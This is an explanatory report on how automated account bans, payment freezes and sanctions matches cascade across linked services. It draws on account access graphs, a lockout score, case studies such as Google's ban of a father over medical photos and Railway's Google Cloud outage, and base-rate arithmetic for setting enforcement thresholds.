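# How automated account bans, fraud blocks and sanctions spread across linked digital services

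## How one automated decision can reach many services

Companies that run online accounts, handle payments or hold money use automated systems to look for fraud, abuse and breaches of sanctions. A flag is a mark these systems put on an account or payment to label it suspicious. An enforcement action is anything the company then does to the customer, from an extra identity check to permanent closure of the account. People use one company's account to sign in to another's service, and companies share payment systems and information about risk, so an enforcement action at one company can cut a person off from several others.

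In November 2026, the developer Ed Andersen described on X how losing access to one Google service had led to his losing others a year earlier. He had tried to pay with his Android phone at a Family Mart convenience store, and the payment failed. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) quotes him as saying that Google then froze his "entire Google Payments account". The freeze stopped his income from AdSense, the Google programme that pays site owners and video makers for carrying advertising. Without AdSense, his YouTube channel lost its place in the YouTube Partner Program, through which channels earn money. Google restored Payments and AdSense after some weeks, and the cause of the freeze is not public.

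Andersen did not write that he had lost his whole Google account. As Sharma points out, that distinction disappeared as the post spread, and Elon Musk was soon writing about people who could not buy food because Google had suspended their accounts. The story rests on one man's short post, but most of it is unsurprising given Google's published rules.

### The parties

YouTube is a platform, a service on which people hold accounts. Google is an identity provider, a company whose account people use to sign in to other companies' services. Under this arrangement, called single sign-on, the other service keeps no password for the user and relies on the identity provider to confirm who the user is. Account recovery, the procedure for getting back in after losing a password, usually relies on a link or code that the service sends to an email address or phone. Someone who loses an email account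 may therefore be unable to reset the passwords for their other accounts.

A card payment involves more companies. The customer's bank issues the card. The shop uses a payment processor to handle card or wallet payments, and the processor works with an acquirer, the bank that connects the shop to the card networks and is responsible for the shop's conduct. A card network such as Visa carries the approval request from the acquirer to the customer's bank. Several of these companies can stop the payment for their own reasons, but a customer paying by phone sees only that the payment failed.

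Two other parties mostly supply information. Identity-check vendors examine documents and personal details for other companies. List keepers maintain lists that others consult, such as a government's sanctions list of people and organisations it is illegal to deal with. Banks and payment firms check their customers and payments against these lists and block those that appear to match.

Financial firms must also carry out "know your customer" (KYC) checks on the identity and background of the people they serve. According to Google's *European merchant identity verification*, European and UK law requires payment providers to withhold a customer's money until they have verified the customer's identity. Google's *Fix a payment hold on your AdSense for YouTube account* describes cases in which Google's bank, or an intermediary bank, requires a creator's date of birth or passport number before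 it will complete a payout. Google then holds the money and gives the creator five business days to reply.

A person can fail such a check without anyone suspecting fraud. The trade news site PPC Land reported on a guitarist, Bernth, whose address-verification letter from Google never arrived, despite several requests for a new one. Ads kept running on his YouTube channel for months while his unpaid earnings accumulated in AdSense.

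### Four routes

An enforcement cascade occurs when one enforcement action causes a user to lose access to further services. It can spread by four routes, which differ in who decides what.

*Lost access* occurs when a person needed the closed account to use other services, and it involves no second decision. If Google disables an account, its owner can no longer use it to sign in to, say, a design tool, even though the tool's maker has no complaint against them. The same thing happens when a payout account is closed and another service requires its users to keep that account active. An account access graph, a diagram of which accounts, devices and credentials a person needs to get into which others, shows these dependencies in advance.

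With *linked accounts*, one company extends its own action to other accounts that it treats as related because they share an owner, device, card, address or other attribute. Google's *Monetization is disabled for my channel* states that copyright strikes and breaches of YouTube's content rules may contribute to a loss of earnings on "all your related accounts". A supposed link can also prompt the first action. On November 28, 2026, a developer who posts as Noah reported that Google had disabled his account. According to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), Google's notice told him that the account appeared to have been created or used with multiple others to break its policies, possibly by a bot. Google restored the account within a day and admitted a false positive, meaning a flag or enforcement action against someone who did nothing wrong.

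Companies decide how many of their services an enforcement action covers. Noah had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding app built on AI agents (AI systems that act on a person's behalf), and many developers concluded that they could lose their email for misusing it. According to Sharma, Google replied that it normally warns users who break its Gemini or Antigravity rules and then disables only that service. Its anti-hijacking systems, which flagged Noah's account, still act on the whole account.

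A *passed-on record* is a risk score, or a report that an account has been closed, that one company gives to another to act on. According to the privacy notice for Google's payments service, last modified in March 2025, Google trains fraud models on people's transactions and sends the resulting scores to merchants and payment firms for use against fraud and abuse. The notice says Google may also share personal information with the card issuer, the payment network and processors. The merchant decides what to do with a score, but a customer it turns away may never learn that there was one.

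In the remaining route, a *common cause*, several companies react separately to the same fact. Suppose a man's name resembles one on a sanctions list. His bank, his payment processor and a marketplace where he sells may each compare his name with the list and stop his money, without communicating about him. This is not strictly a chain, because no company's action causes another's. It belongs with the other routes because the customer cannot tell the difference from outside, and will look for the wrong remedy if he assumes that one company alerted the rest.

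### Where Andersen's chain fits

The freeze of the Payments account is the hardest step to classify. Google's *Verify your identity or payment info* lists strange activity and legal or regulatory reasons as grounds for checking a customer. If Google's own system froze the account in response to the purchase, that enforcement action started the cascade. If a card issuer's refusal or another company's report prompted the freeze, the cascade began earlier, with a record passed on to Google.

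Linked accounts are the best explanation for how a restriction could spread from Payments to AdSense. Google's *Manage business payments profiles* explains that a single payments profile can hold both the cards someone buys with and the history of payouts to them as a seller. Google can hold ad earnings for up to 35 days while it reviews the account, which is at least consistent with a stoppage of some weeks. Such a restriction may also affect services beyond AdSense. Google's *Verify your account*, a form for people whose account Google has suspended over unverified information, lists Google Play, Ads, Workspace and Cloud in its menu of affected services.

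This step could instead be called lost access, because AdSense had no working account to pay into. That depends on whether Google decided to stop AdSense or AdSense simply stopped working, which Andersen's post does not make clear. One unanswered identity check may also have stopped both the account and AdSense at once, in which case the order in which he noticed the losses would be misleading.

The spread from AdSense to YouTube is plainly a case of lost access. Every channel in the Partner Program must have an active, approved AdSense for YouTube account, and under Google's *Monetization is paused for my channel*, a channel without one stops earning until its owner links one. This can happen without anyone at YouTube finding anything wrong with the videos. However, the same rules call this a pause and keep the channel in the programme, whereas Andersen wrote "suspended". He may have been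 using the word loosely, or YouTube may have taken a separate, more serious step.

A pause ends when the owner links a working AdSense account. After a suspension from the programme, the owner must appeal within 21 days or reapply after 90 days, according to Google. An owner who mistakes a pause for a suspension could spend weeks defending videos that did not cause the pause.

The same holds for cascades generally, because the route determines who is able to undo the damage:

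- After lost access, the owner needs the key back, or a substitute for it. For a paused YouTube channel a new AdSense account will do. Approval usually takes a day or so, but two to four weeks if Google has to post a code to the owner's address.
- Where a company has acted on linked accounts, a substitute may make matters worse, since the new account shares the old one's owner and perhaps its card. The company has to withdraw its original finding or accept that the accounts are unrelated.
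- A passed-on record needs correcting at its origin, and then every company that received it has to learn of the correction. Persuading only the last company in the line leaves the record in circulation.
- With a common cause there is no origin to go back to. The man with the unlucky name must prove who he is to the bank, the processor and the marketplace in turn.

Reversing a decision does not always restore linked services automatically, even within one company. After Google reinstates an AdSense account that it had disabled over invalid traffic, ads can take 48 hours to return, and the owner may have to reconnect the YouTube channel manually, according to Google's *My AdSense for YouTube account was disabled for invalid traffic*. Some losses are permanent, since Google pays nothing for the time a channel was paused, and the channel loses its paying members after 120 days.

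### Why companies automate enforcement

The usual reason given for letting software make such decisions is volume. According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company suspended more than 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025 and blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. That is about 68,000 accounts and 23 million ads a day. Spending one minute on each of those ads would take about 47,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year, not counting the time needed for ads that Google approved.

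The argument is weaker for accounts. Having a person spend ten minutes on each case before suspension would take about 1,400 people, which is expensive but possible for a company of Google's size. Google (2026) reports banning more than 80,000 developer accounts from Google Play, its app store, in 2025, or roughly 220 a day. Such volumes justify automatic detection more than automatic closure. Google also reports that better models cut wrongful advertiser suspensions by 80% in 2025, but it does not say how many remained, and even a low error rate produces many false positives across millions of honest accounts.

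Slow or overly cautious enforcement also harms people, usually ones who have never heard of the account in question. The Reuters journalists Horwitz and Tham obtained internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that estimated there were 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day on its platforms. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. Likely scammers below that threshold were charged higher rates but could keep advertising. Fortune (2025), drawing on the same reporting, adds that Meta limited the revenue it would give up to fight suspicious advertisers to 0.15% of its total, about $135 million. Search Engine Journal notes that Meta disputes another estimate in the documents, that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue. A 95% threshold protects some honest advertisers from bans,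 but it also lets some scammers continue to defraud people.

The law also gives companies reasons to freeze accounts. KYC rules and sanctions leave payment firms little freedom to delay, and platforms face growing pressure over scams. In October 2026, Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging that the company had profited from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). A company faces no comparable penalty for shutting out a convenience-store customer for a few weeks, so a cautious compliance department will tend to freeze an account when in doubt.

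A thief who takes over a popular YouTube channel can show a scam to its subscribers within minutes, long before a reviewer opens the case. *YouTube halts uploads on suspected hacked channels, typically for 24 hours* (Rijo, 2026) describes how YouTube responds by pausing five features, including uploads and live streams, on a channel it suspects has been hijacked. YouTube may also make recent videos private. Reviews typically take 24 hours, and if YouTube confirms the hijack, the limits stay until the owner has secured the account. The restriction is automatic and fast, but it applies to the features a thief would use, and YouTube can stop an upload without freezing the owner's payments.

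## Working out which accounts depend on which

When a company closes an account, the damage depends largely on what else the owner used it to get into. Few people could list this from memory, because the links build up one at a time, as they add a recovery address or click "sign in with Google". *User account access graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović, Sasse and colleagues, 2019) introduced a diagram of all these links, called an account access graph, to find both the weak points a thief could use and the ways an owner could be locked out.

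### Drawing the graph

Each account, device and credential (such as a password, PIN or fingerprint) is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to open the second. Arrows of the same colour leading to a node show one way to open it, and the owner needs everything they come from. Arrows of a different colour show an alternative way. Recovery routes work the same way but have dashed arrows.

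Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, give the example of a phone and a mailbox. Unlocking the phone requires the phone itself and either a fingerprint or a PIN. The mailbox opens with a password or, if the owner forgets it, a code sent by text message. The phone shows incoming texts on its lock screen, so anyone holding it can read the code without unlocking it. The unlocked phone also gives access to the mailbox, because the email app stays signed in. However, an open session may not let the owner change the password, so the mailbox is represented by two nodes, one for full control and one for everyday use.

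To draw a person's account graph, the researchers first asked which devices the person used and how they unlocked them, where they kept their passwords, and which email accounts they had. For each important account, the researchers then asked what the person needed to sign in, how they would reset the password, and whether a device was usually signed in already. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis at ETH Zurich, proposes building the graph automatically from a person's email archive and the data exports that privacy law entitles them to.

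### Scoring how easily an owner could be locked out

Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, turn the graph into a number, the accessibility score. It estimates how many things an owner would have to lose before losing the account. Their example would fit someone who signs in with a remembered password plus a code from a tablet or phone, and who can also recover the account using the phone alone. The calculation has five steps:

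1. Write the ways in as a formula, replacing each password or code with whatever the owner needs to produce it. This gives (Memory and (Tablet or Phone)) or Phone.
2. Expand it into separate routes: (Memory and Tablet) or (Memory and Phone) or Phone.
3. Remove any route that contains a shorter one. The phone is enough by itself, so "Memory and Phone" adds nothing. This leaves (Memory and Tablet) or Phone.
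4. Give each item a value of 1 divided by the number of times it appears. Here every item appears once and is worth 1.
5. Take the lowest value within each route, then add the routes together: min(1, 1) + 1 = 2.

With a score of 2, the owner can lose any one item and still get in. Losing both the phone and the tablet locks the owner out, and so does losing the phone and forgetting the password.

The division in step 4 stops one item from counting as several safeguards. If the routes were (Phone and Memory) or (Phone and Tablet), the phone would count as a half in each, and the score would be 1, which is correct because losing the phone blocks both. The score never overstates how many items an owner must lose to be locked out, but it can understate it. For example, an account that opens with any two of three items scores 1.5, but its owner would have to lose two to be locked out.

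In January 2023, Büttner and Gruschka surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Ten of the Google users and 17 of the Apple users could have lost their accounts by losing a single item. In 26 of those 27 cases, the item was the person's main phone. Only eight of the Google users had backup codes, which are one-time codes that an owner can print and keep.

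These figures are early evidence from a small sample. Google started supporting passkeys, which are sign-in keys stored on a device and used instead of a password, only after the survey. Passkeys have probably not removed phones and mailboxes from many graphs, though, because account recovery still relied on text messages and email in 2025 (Rao, 2025, *Lost and Found*). The Apple model also left out recovery through customer service, so some of the 17 might have got back in that way. Google may ask for different proof when a sign-in looks unusual, which a fixed graph cannot represent. An account with several routes in the graph may therefore have fewer when its owner signs in from a new phone in another country.

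The interviews by Hammann and colleagues, held in February and March 2020, give a better idea of how these arrangements come about. The 20 participants were young, with an average age of 25.5, and most said they were interested in information security. Their graphs had between 30 and 59 nodes, and even these were incomplete. In 14 of the 20 graphs, a device gave access to more than any account or password did. Two participants described being locked out after routine changes. One moved to another country, gave up an old phone number, and could not receive the codes for two email accounts for 30 days. The other changed phones and needed two months to get back into a gaming platform.

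### Deleting a provider instead of a phone

Both studies deal mainly with thieves, lost devices and forgotten passwords. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest published work to a treatment of account bans, because its graphs can gain or lose accounts and credentials over time. The extension below, which deletes everything that one company's enforcement action would take away, is new in this report.

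To find which accounts a closure would cut off, the owner first removes every node it would disable. They then list what they would still have, including things they remember, working devices, papers, and open sessions with other companies. Any account with a complete route from those things is safe and can be used to open others. The owner repeats this step until no more accounts open, and any accounts still unopened are lost.

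The analysis should work forwards from what the owner still has, because accounts sometimes depend on each other in a circle. One interview participant kept an encrypted password file in cloud storage, and kept the password for the cloud storage in that file. This works as long as at least one device stays signed in, but after a closure or a forced sign-out, the owner can't reach the file without the password stored inside it.

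A bank login might need a password and a code sent by text message, but let the customer restore access by email. The customer keeps the password in a vault, an app that stores passwords. The formula is (Vault and Phone line) or Mailbox, which scores 2, so losing any one of the three would be an inconvenience but would not lock the customer out.

If one company, A, supplies all three through the same account, replacing each item with the company that can withdraw it gives (A and A) or A, which reduces to A. The score falls to 1, and the three apparent safeguards would all fail at once.

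Whether moving something to a second company, B, solves the problem depends on what the customer moves and on the bank's rules. Many banks would not accept an email alone, so the table also covers a bank that lets customers reset the password by email but always requires the text code. Each cell shows which companies the customer still needs, with the score in brackets.

| Arrangement | Email alone restores access | Text code always required |
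|---|---|---|
| A supplies everything | A (1) | A (1) |
| Mailbox moves to B | A or B (2) | A (1) |
| Phone line moves to B | A (1) | A and B (1) |
| Mailbox and phone line move to B | B (1) | B (1) |

Only one of these changes raises the score. Moving the phone line can make things worse if the bank always requires the code, because either company could then lock the customer out. Splitting accounts between companies helps when any one of the accounts will do, but it hurts when the owner needs all of them. With the stricter bank, the customer needs another way to prove their identity, such as visiting a branch.

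A company may also close only part of an account, as Google says it normally does for misuse of its Gemini or Antigravity services. The test is therefore worth running twice, once assuming the whole account is lost and once assuming the only loss is the service most likely to lead to a ban.

### Mark's phone number

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports a case very similar to the bank example. It identifies the father only as Mark, a stay-at-home parent in San Francisco who had used Gmail since the mid-2000s. In February 2021 his son had a painful swelling in the groin. Mark took photos on his Android phone to track it, and the phone automatically backed them up to Google. His wife then called a nurse, who asked for photos before a video appointment, and his wife sent some of Mark's. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection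 cleared up.

Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. Its software had flagged the images as possible child sexual abuse material. In such cases, a human reviewer confirms the finding before Google locks the account and files a report. Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal a few days later without giving a reason.

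He lost his email, his contacts and the photos of his son's first years. He also lost his phone service, which was with Google Fi, and had to get a new number from another carrier. He could no longer sign in to many of his accounts with other companies, because they still sent security codes to his old number and email address, though none of them had decided to block him. He depended on Google to receive codes by both text and email, which had seemed like separate methods.

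The closure also kept the police from reaching Mark. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his Google data within a week of the photos. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation only in December 2021, when a letter arrived by post.

Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google rejected that appeal too. Google told The New York Times that it stood by its decision and that reviewers had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it was probably a family moment from one morning. In mid-2022 Google told him it was permanently deleting the account. He considered suing but decided it was not worth the cost of about $7,000.

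Cassio, a father in Houston, went through much the same thing that week while buying a house. When he asked his mortgage broker to use a new email address, the broker became suspicious, and Cassio's estate agent had to vouch for him. Police cleared him too. Neither man got his account back, though one retrieved some of the data that Google had given to the police, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. Google changed its appeals process for such cases at the end of 2022 (Tsai, 2023, *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*), and it now reviews each appeal up to twice.

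Mark could have used the graph to foresee losing access to his security codes, but not losing his photos, because it shows which accounts can be reached through another and not what each one contains. Anyone using the graph to plan for a closure would also need to note, beside each node, any data stored only in that account.

### Buttfield-Addison's gift card

In December 2025, Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian developer who has written more than 20 books on programming for Apple devices, tried to redeem a $500 Apple gift card he had bought from a large retail chain to pay for online storage. He writes on his blog that the code failed, and that the seller suggested the card had been compromised and agreed to replace it (Buttfield-Addison, 2025). Soon afterwards, Apple closed the account he had held for about 25 years.

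Apple's support staff told him that only the "Media and Services" side of the account was blocked, but his devices also signed him out of iMessage and he could not sign back in. Repeated errors stopped him from downloading his photos. He lost the use of thousands of dollars' worth of software and media, and he estimated that over $30,000 of hardware was partly or wholly useless.

Apple asked him to send documents through a system that required an Apple account, so he needed the closed account to reopen it. A graph would have shown this dependency. A senior adviser suggested that he open a new account, but he was afraid that Apple might link it to the closed one through his devices and treat it as an attempt to get around the ban. He could then also have lost his place in Apple's developer programme.

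His post appeared on December 13 and spread quickly through the technology press. Someone from Apple's Executive Relations team, which handles serious complaints, contacted him the next day, and on December 18 told him the account was working again. Apple said that somebody had already redeemed the card, probably after tampering with it, and that his account "was caught by that".

Tsai (2025), in *Locked Out of Apple Account Due to Gift Card*, quotes a report in which a senior Apple support adviser called it very unlikely that the gift card alone had caused the account closure. Apple has not published its reasons. TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Saga Ends Well, but Risks Remain* (2025) found more than a thousand discussions when searching Apple's support forums for "gift card disabled". The search does not show how many of those people had lost an account, or why, but the problem is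 evidently not confined to one well-known author. Few of the others would have had his contacts inside Apple or his press coverage.

Almost all the losses Buttfield-Addison listed were inside Apple's own services, whereas Mark's spread to other companies. Buttfield-Addison's case is harder to foresee with a graph, because an account owner can find out which address a bank uses for its codes but has no good way to learn that blocking Apple's media services will also disrupt messaging. If a company does not publish how its services depend on one another, it is sensible to assume that they will all fail together.

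### Railway's customers

Businesses have the same problem on a larger scale, and their customers can lose services because of an account they have never heard of. Railway, a company that runs software for developers, has over three million users and hosts about 10 million services, databases and other programs, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). Some of these programs run on Railway's own machines, and others on computers it rents from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS).

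On May 19, 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account and many other customers' accounts. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) calls the suspension incorrect. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage.

Everything Railway ran on Google Cloud stopped immediately. Customers' software on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running, and people could still reach it for a short time. However, the servers that sent visitors to the right machine got their routing data from a system that Railway ran on Google Cloud. They held temporary copies of that data, which began to expire at 22:35 UTC, about 15 minutes after the suspension. Eventually every service that Railway hosted, in every region, was unreachable, even though the software on AWS was still working.

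Railway appeared to have three alternatives, but a customer's program on AWS needed both AWS and Google. Moving the phone line in the bank example creates the same problem. The engineers had tested the system that supplied the directions, and it could survive the loss of several machines. But all of those machines belonged to one account, and that account failed. Switching off machines one by one would never have found this weakness.

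Google restored access to the account at 22:29, within 20 minutes of the first alarm, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Disks, computers and network connections each had to come back separately, and the network was down until about 01:30. Railway's systems had also lost their stored data and sent an unusual number of requests to GitHub, where many of Railway's customers keep their code. GitHub's automatic limits then restricted Railway's connection, which blocked some customers from signing in and stopped new versions of their software from going out.

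People can also depend on accounts that belong to someone else, which a graph of their own accounts would not show. In spring 2026, Microsoft suspended the accounts of the developers behind VeraCrypt, which encrypts disks, and WireGuard, which secures network connections, as heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* reported. Both programs rely on drivers, low-level components that Windows accepts only if the developer has signed them through one of these accounts. The developers therefore could not send updates, including any security fixes, to their Windows users. The cause appears to have been a new identity-verification rule, although at least one affected developer had already completed the check, according to Tom's Guide's *Windscribe and WireGuard have Microsoft developer accounts frozen in surprise verification mix-up*.

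### What owners can change, and what it costs

The easiest improvement for most people is to open a mailbox at a second company and set their important accounts to use it for recovery. This only helps if the mailbox can itself be recovered without relying on the first company. It also adds another account to look after and gives thieves another way in. In Büttner and Gruschka's survey, most Google accounts scored low on security mainly because they had a recovery email address, but the researchers rated every recovery mailbox as weak because they could not examine each one.

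An owner can go further and use an email address at their own domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. If the email provider closes the account, the owner can point the domain at another provider and receive new messages there, including password resets. Old mail does not move with the domain. A domain requires a yearly fee and some technical effort, and the company that registers it, the registrar, can also suspend a customer. Forgetting to renew may be worse than a ban, because a stranger can then buy the domain and receive the owner's reset links. Having his own domain would have helped Mark with the codes sent by email, but not with those sent to his phone.

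Printed backup codes would have helped with both, at any service that offers them. They are free and work without a phone line or a mailbox. Once Google has closed an account, the backup codes for that account are useless, but codes for the other accounts it protects become valuable. One interview participant disliked the idea of leaving printed codes where family members might find them.

Using a separate password for each service can also keep one locked account from blocking access to others. The NZ Herald reported that Watkins, an Australian medical worker, could no longer order from McDonald's after her Google account was locked over a video, because she used Google to sign in to the McDonald's app. But separate sign-ins mean more passwords, and people with many passwords tend to reuse them. Tsai advises people who use passkeys to make sure they have another way to sign in to websites,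 since even a full backup of a Mac will not restore its passkeys while iCloud, Apple's online storage and syncing service, is unavailable.

Some people split their activity between two accounts at the same company. A reader commenting on TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Leads to Apple Account Lockout* (2025) described losing access to his Apple store account for several days, while his photos stayed safe under a separate Apple ID. Tsai recommends that developers keep personal and business accounts apart for the same reason. Separating them late can leave records behind. A developer who moved more than ten apps to another account told Tsai that the transfers went smoothly but the sales reports did not move. A company can easily link two accounts that share a phone and a payment card, so separate accounts protect better against a fault in one account than against a ban on the person.

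Only a copy made beforehand, not any of these measures, saves the contents of a closed account. Google states that for some violations it disables accounts without letting the owner download anything. Exports take time and storage, and they start going out of date immediately. Buttfield-Addison had backups of most of his data, but no device large enough for his full six-terabyte photo library, and he could not properly back up documents that several people were editing together.

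Just as a person can keep a second mailbox, a business can keep a second supplier that can take over without the first. Railway is now spreading its databases across AWS and its own machines, and plans to keep Google Cloud only as a reserve. To do this, it must rebuild much of its network and pay for capacity that may sit idle. One of its customers made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud the day after the outage began.

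## Deciding when to act on a flag and how widely

A company's decision to act against an account usually begins with a signal, such as a sign-in from a new country. Software combines the signal with others into a score, and the company acts if the score passes a threshold. It must also choose what action to take and how many of the customer's accounts and services to include. A person or another program may review the case before or after the company acts, or there may be no review.

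On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, at the height of a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that, according to organisers, the account was down for about 90 minutes and its administrators were locked out for several hours. Andy Stone, a Meta vice-president, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) attributes this finding to Instagram's engineers. According to *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (The News International, 2026), the tool was reading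 at roughly four times normal human speed, and Meta apologised for the mistake.

If Meta's second explanation is right, something was reading Instagram very fast, so the signal was accurate and the problems came in the later stages. Fast reading may mean that someone is copying data in bulk, but it may also mean that an organiser is using software to keep up with a busy day, and the score apparently did not separate the two. Suspending the account was also a poor response to fast reading, which Meta could have slowed down or asked an administrator to confirm. The suspension hid the coalition's posts from its followers, although the posts had not caused the flag.

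### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that a service has 1,000,000 accounts and that 100 of them belong to real abusers. Its detector catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest accounts. The results are:

- True flags: 95% of 100, which is 95.
- False flags: 0.1% of 999,900, which is about 1,000.
- Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are real violations: 95 out of 1,095, or about 9%.

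If the service closed every flagged account, it would shut out more than ten honest people for each abuser. The detector flags only a small share of honest accounts, but there are so many of them that those flagged by mistake outnumber the abusers.

Precision therefore depends on how common abuse is. If 10,000 of the million accounts were abusive, the same detector would correctly flag 9,500 and wrongly flag 990, for a precision of about 91%. A company that tests its detector on a sample in which half the accounts are abusive will measure a precision of 99.9%, but may get a much lower precision in actual use. Successful enforcement can also lower precision. If bans cut the number of abusers from 100 to 20, the detector will find 19 of them and still produce about 1,000 false flags.

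A detector that catches 95% of abusers may be right about only 9% of the accounts it flags, as in the example here. The 95% threshold that Reuters found in Meta's documents on scam advertisers is instead how certain Meta's systems had to be about an advertiser before banning it. For 95% of its flags to be correct while it still caught 95 abusers, the detector in the example could wrongly flag only five accounts, or one in every 200,000 honest ones. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but usually lets more abusers through.

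A second review can clear most of the honest customers without losing many abusers. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,095 flagged accounts would take about 183 hours, or roughly five weeks for one person. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real abusers and wrongly confirm 2% of the honest customers, about 86 abusers and 20 honest customers remain flagged, and precision rises to 81%. However, the reviewers must be able to notice what the detector missed. A reviewer who sees the same photo with no more context than the software had may well make the same mistake, which is probably what happened with Mark's medical pictures of his son.

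### How certain a company needs to be

Whether a precision of 9% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged account is abusive, *H* the harm that an action prevents if the account is abusive, and *C* the harm it does to the customer if the account is not. Acting does more good than harm when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

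Suppose an abuser would do $500 of harm if the company did nothing, and any of the actions below would prevent it. The amounts are illustrative. The last column shows how many of the 999,900 honest accounts the company could wrongly flag while catching 95 abusers.

| Action | Harm to an honest customer | Precision needed | Tolerable false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra identity check | $1 | 0.2% | 47,500 (4.8%) |
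| One-day pause of some features | $25 | 5% | 1,900 (0.19%) |
| One service blocked | $500 | 50% | 95 (about 0.01%) |
| Whole account closed | $9,500 | 95% | 5 (0.0005%) |

With 1,000 false flags, the detector in the example is accurate enough to justify an extra check or a one-day pause. False flags would have to fall to about 100 before the company could reasonably block a service, and to 5 before it could close accounts.

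The table compares each action with doing nothing, which makes the severe ones look better than they are. If a pause already prevents $450 of the harm, closing the account prevents only $50 more and costs an honest customer a further $9,475. The company should then be about 99.5% certain of abuse before it goes beyond the pause. But a pause ends, and an abuser may wait it out. Some harms are also so serious that a company should act on much weaker evidence, at least until someone has reviewed the case.

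The formula can also be used to work out what ratio of harms would justify a given threshold. Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as letting a scammer continue. That seems hard to defend if harm to the scammer's victims is included. The threshold is easier to understand if a company counts only its own losses. It loses fees when it bans an advertiser, but closing a free account costs it almost nothing, however much the account's owner loses.

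### From an extra check to a closed account

An extra check, such as a code sent to a phone, takes most honest people a minute. It works best when the company doubts who is using the account, because the real owner can pass it and a thief often can't. It is much less useful against a scammer who owns the account and has a working phone. Some honest people also fail it, including those who have just changed their number.

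Pausing a feature makes sense when the company knows how an abuser would do harm and has little time to act. The restriction can apply to a single video. Under YouTube's *Limited features for certain videos*, a video that comes close to breaking the rules stays online behind a warning, without comments, likes, suggested videos or ads. The channel gets no strike, and its owner can appeal through a link in the notification email.

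Blocking a person from a whole service makes sense when they have misused only that product. Google's *Your account is disabled* says that someone who breaks a service's own rules may lose access to that service or the ability to sign in to any Google service. The rules do not explain how Google chooses between the two, although the choice may determine whether a user loses only a coding tool or also 20 years of email.

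Closing a whole account is easiest to justify when the person is dangerous whichever feature they use, or when the account has no real owner because a program created it for spam. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, considered a case of the first kind in June 2026. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after two posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed with the closure but criticised how Meta had reached the decision.

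Meta can disable an account immediately for one serious enough violation, or after repeated lesser ones. For a lesser violation, it removes the post and may add a strike, which expires after a year. Penalties grow as strikes add up. Facebook can suspend a user for increasing periods, but on Instagram the only step before permanent closure is a ban on live broadcasting. Meta restricted one account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and the account could still post during every restriction.

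Only Instagram users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so the penalty has no effect on most people. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period, which would stop the posts that broke the rules, and imposing long but temporary suspensions for some serious violations. A company with only very mild and permanent penalties will either act too late or do too much. Wrongly leaving an account open can also be dangerous. In this case, Meta failed to review the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew.

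Even a careful user might struggle to work out how close they are to a restriction. The Board found that Meta lists five strikes on one page and ten on another as the point at which a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days.

*Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that a July 2025 rule change allows Meta to disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content. The previous version of the rule mentioned only restricting some products and features. Stronger action against people who seek out such material is understandable, but people can like a post by accident, so a single like is weak evidence for closing an account.

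### A paused channel and a suspended account

On October 21, 2026, YouTube introduced a pause for channels it suspects have been hijacked, aimed at what a hijacker might do. According to Rijo, it covers uploading videos, live streaming, making private videos visible, creating or adding to playlists, and uploading custom thumbnails. The pause protects the channel's owner as well as its subscribers, because YouTube may give the channel strikes or close it over what a thief posts.

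When YouTube pauses a channel, the owner and any managers lose the same features as the suspected thief, so a creator with a video due that day will have to wait. The channel stays up during the review, with a banner explaining the restriction, and the features come back at once if the review finds nothing wrong. YouTube has not made clear whether someone inside a paused channel can still delete videos or change its email settings, so the protection may be incomplete.

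Noah, the developer whose Google account was disabled in November 2026, had no such intermediate stage. Google had required an identity check before he could use the models in Antigravity, and he lost the account while trying to complete it. According to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned*, it was a secondary account he had created a few years earlier. Google warned in its notice that it would consider deleting the account from October 24, 2027.

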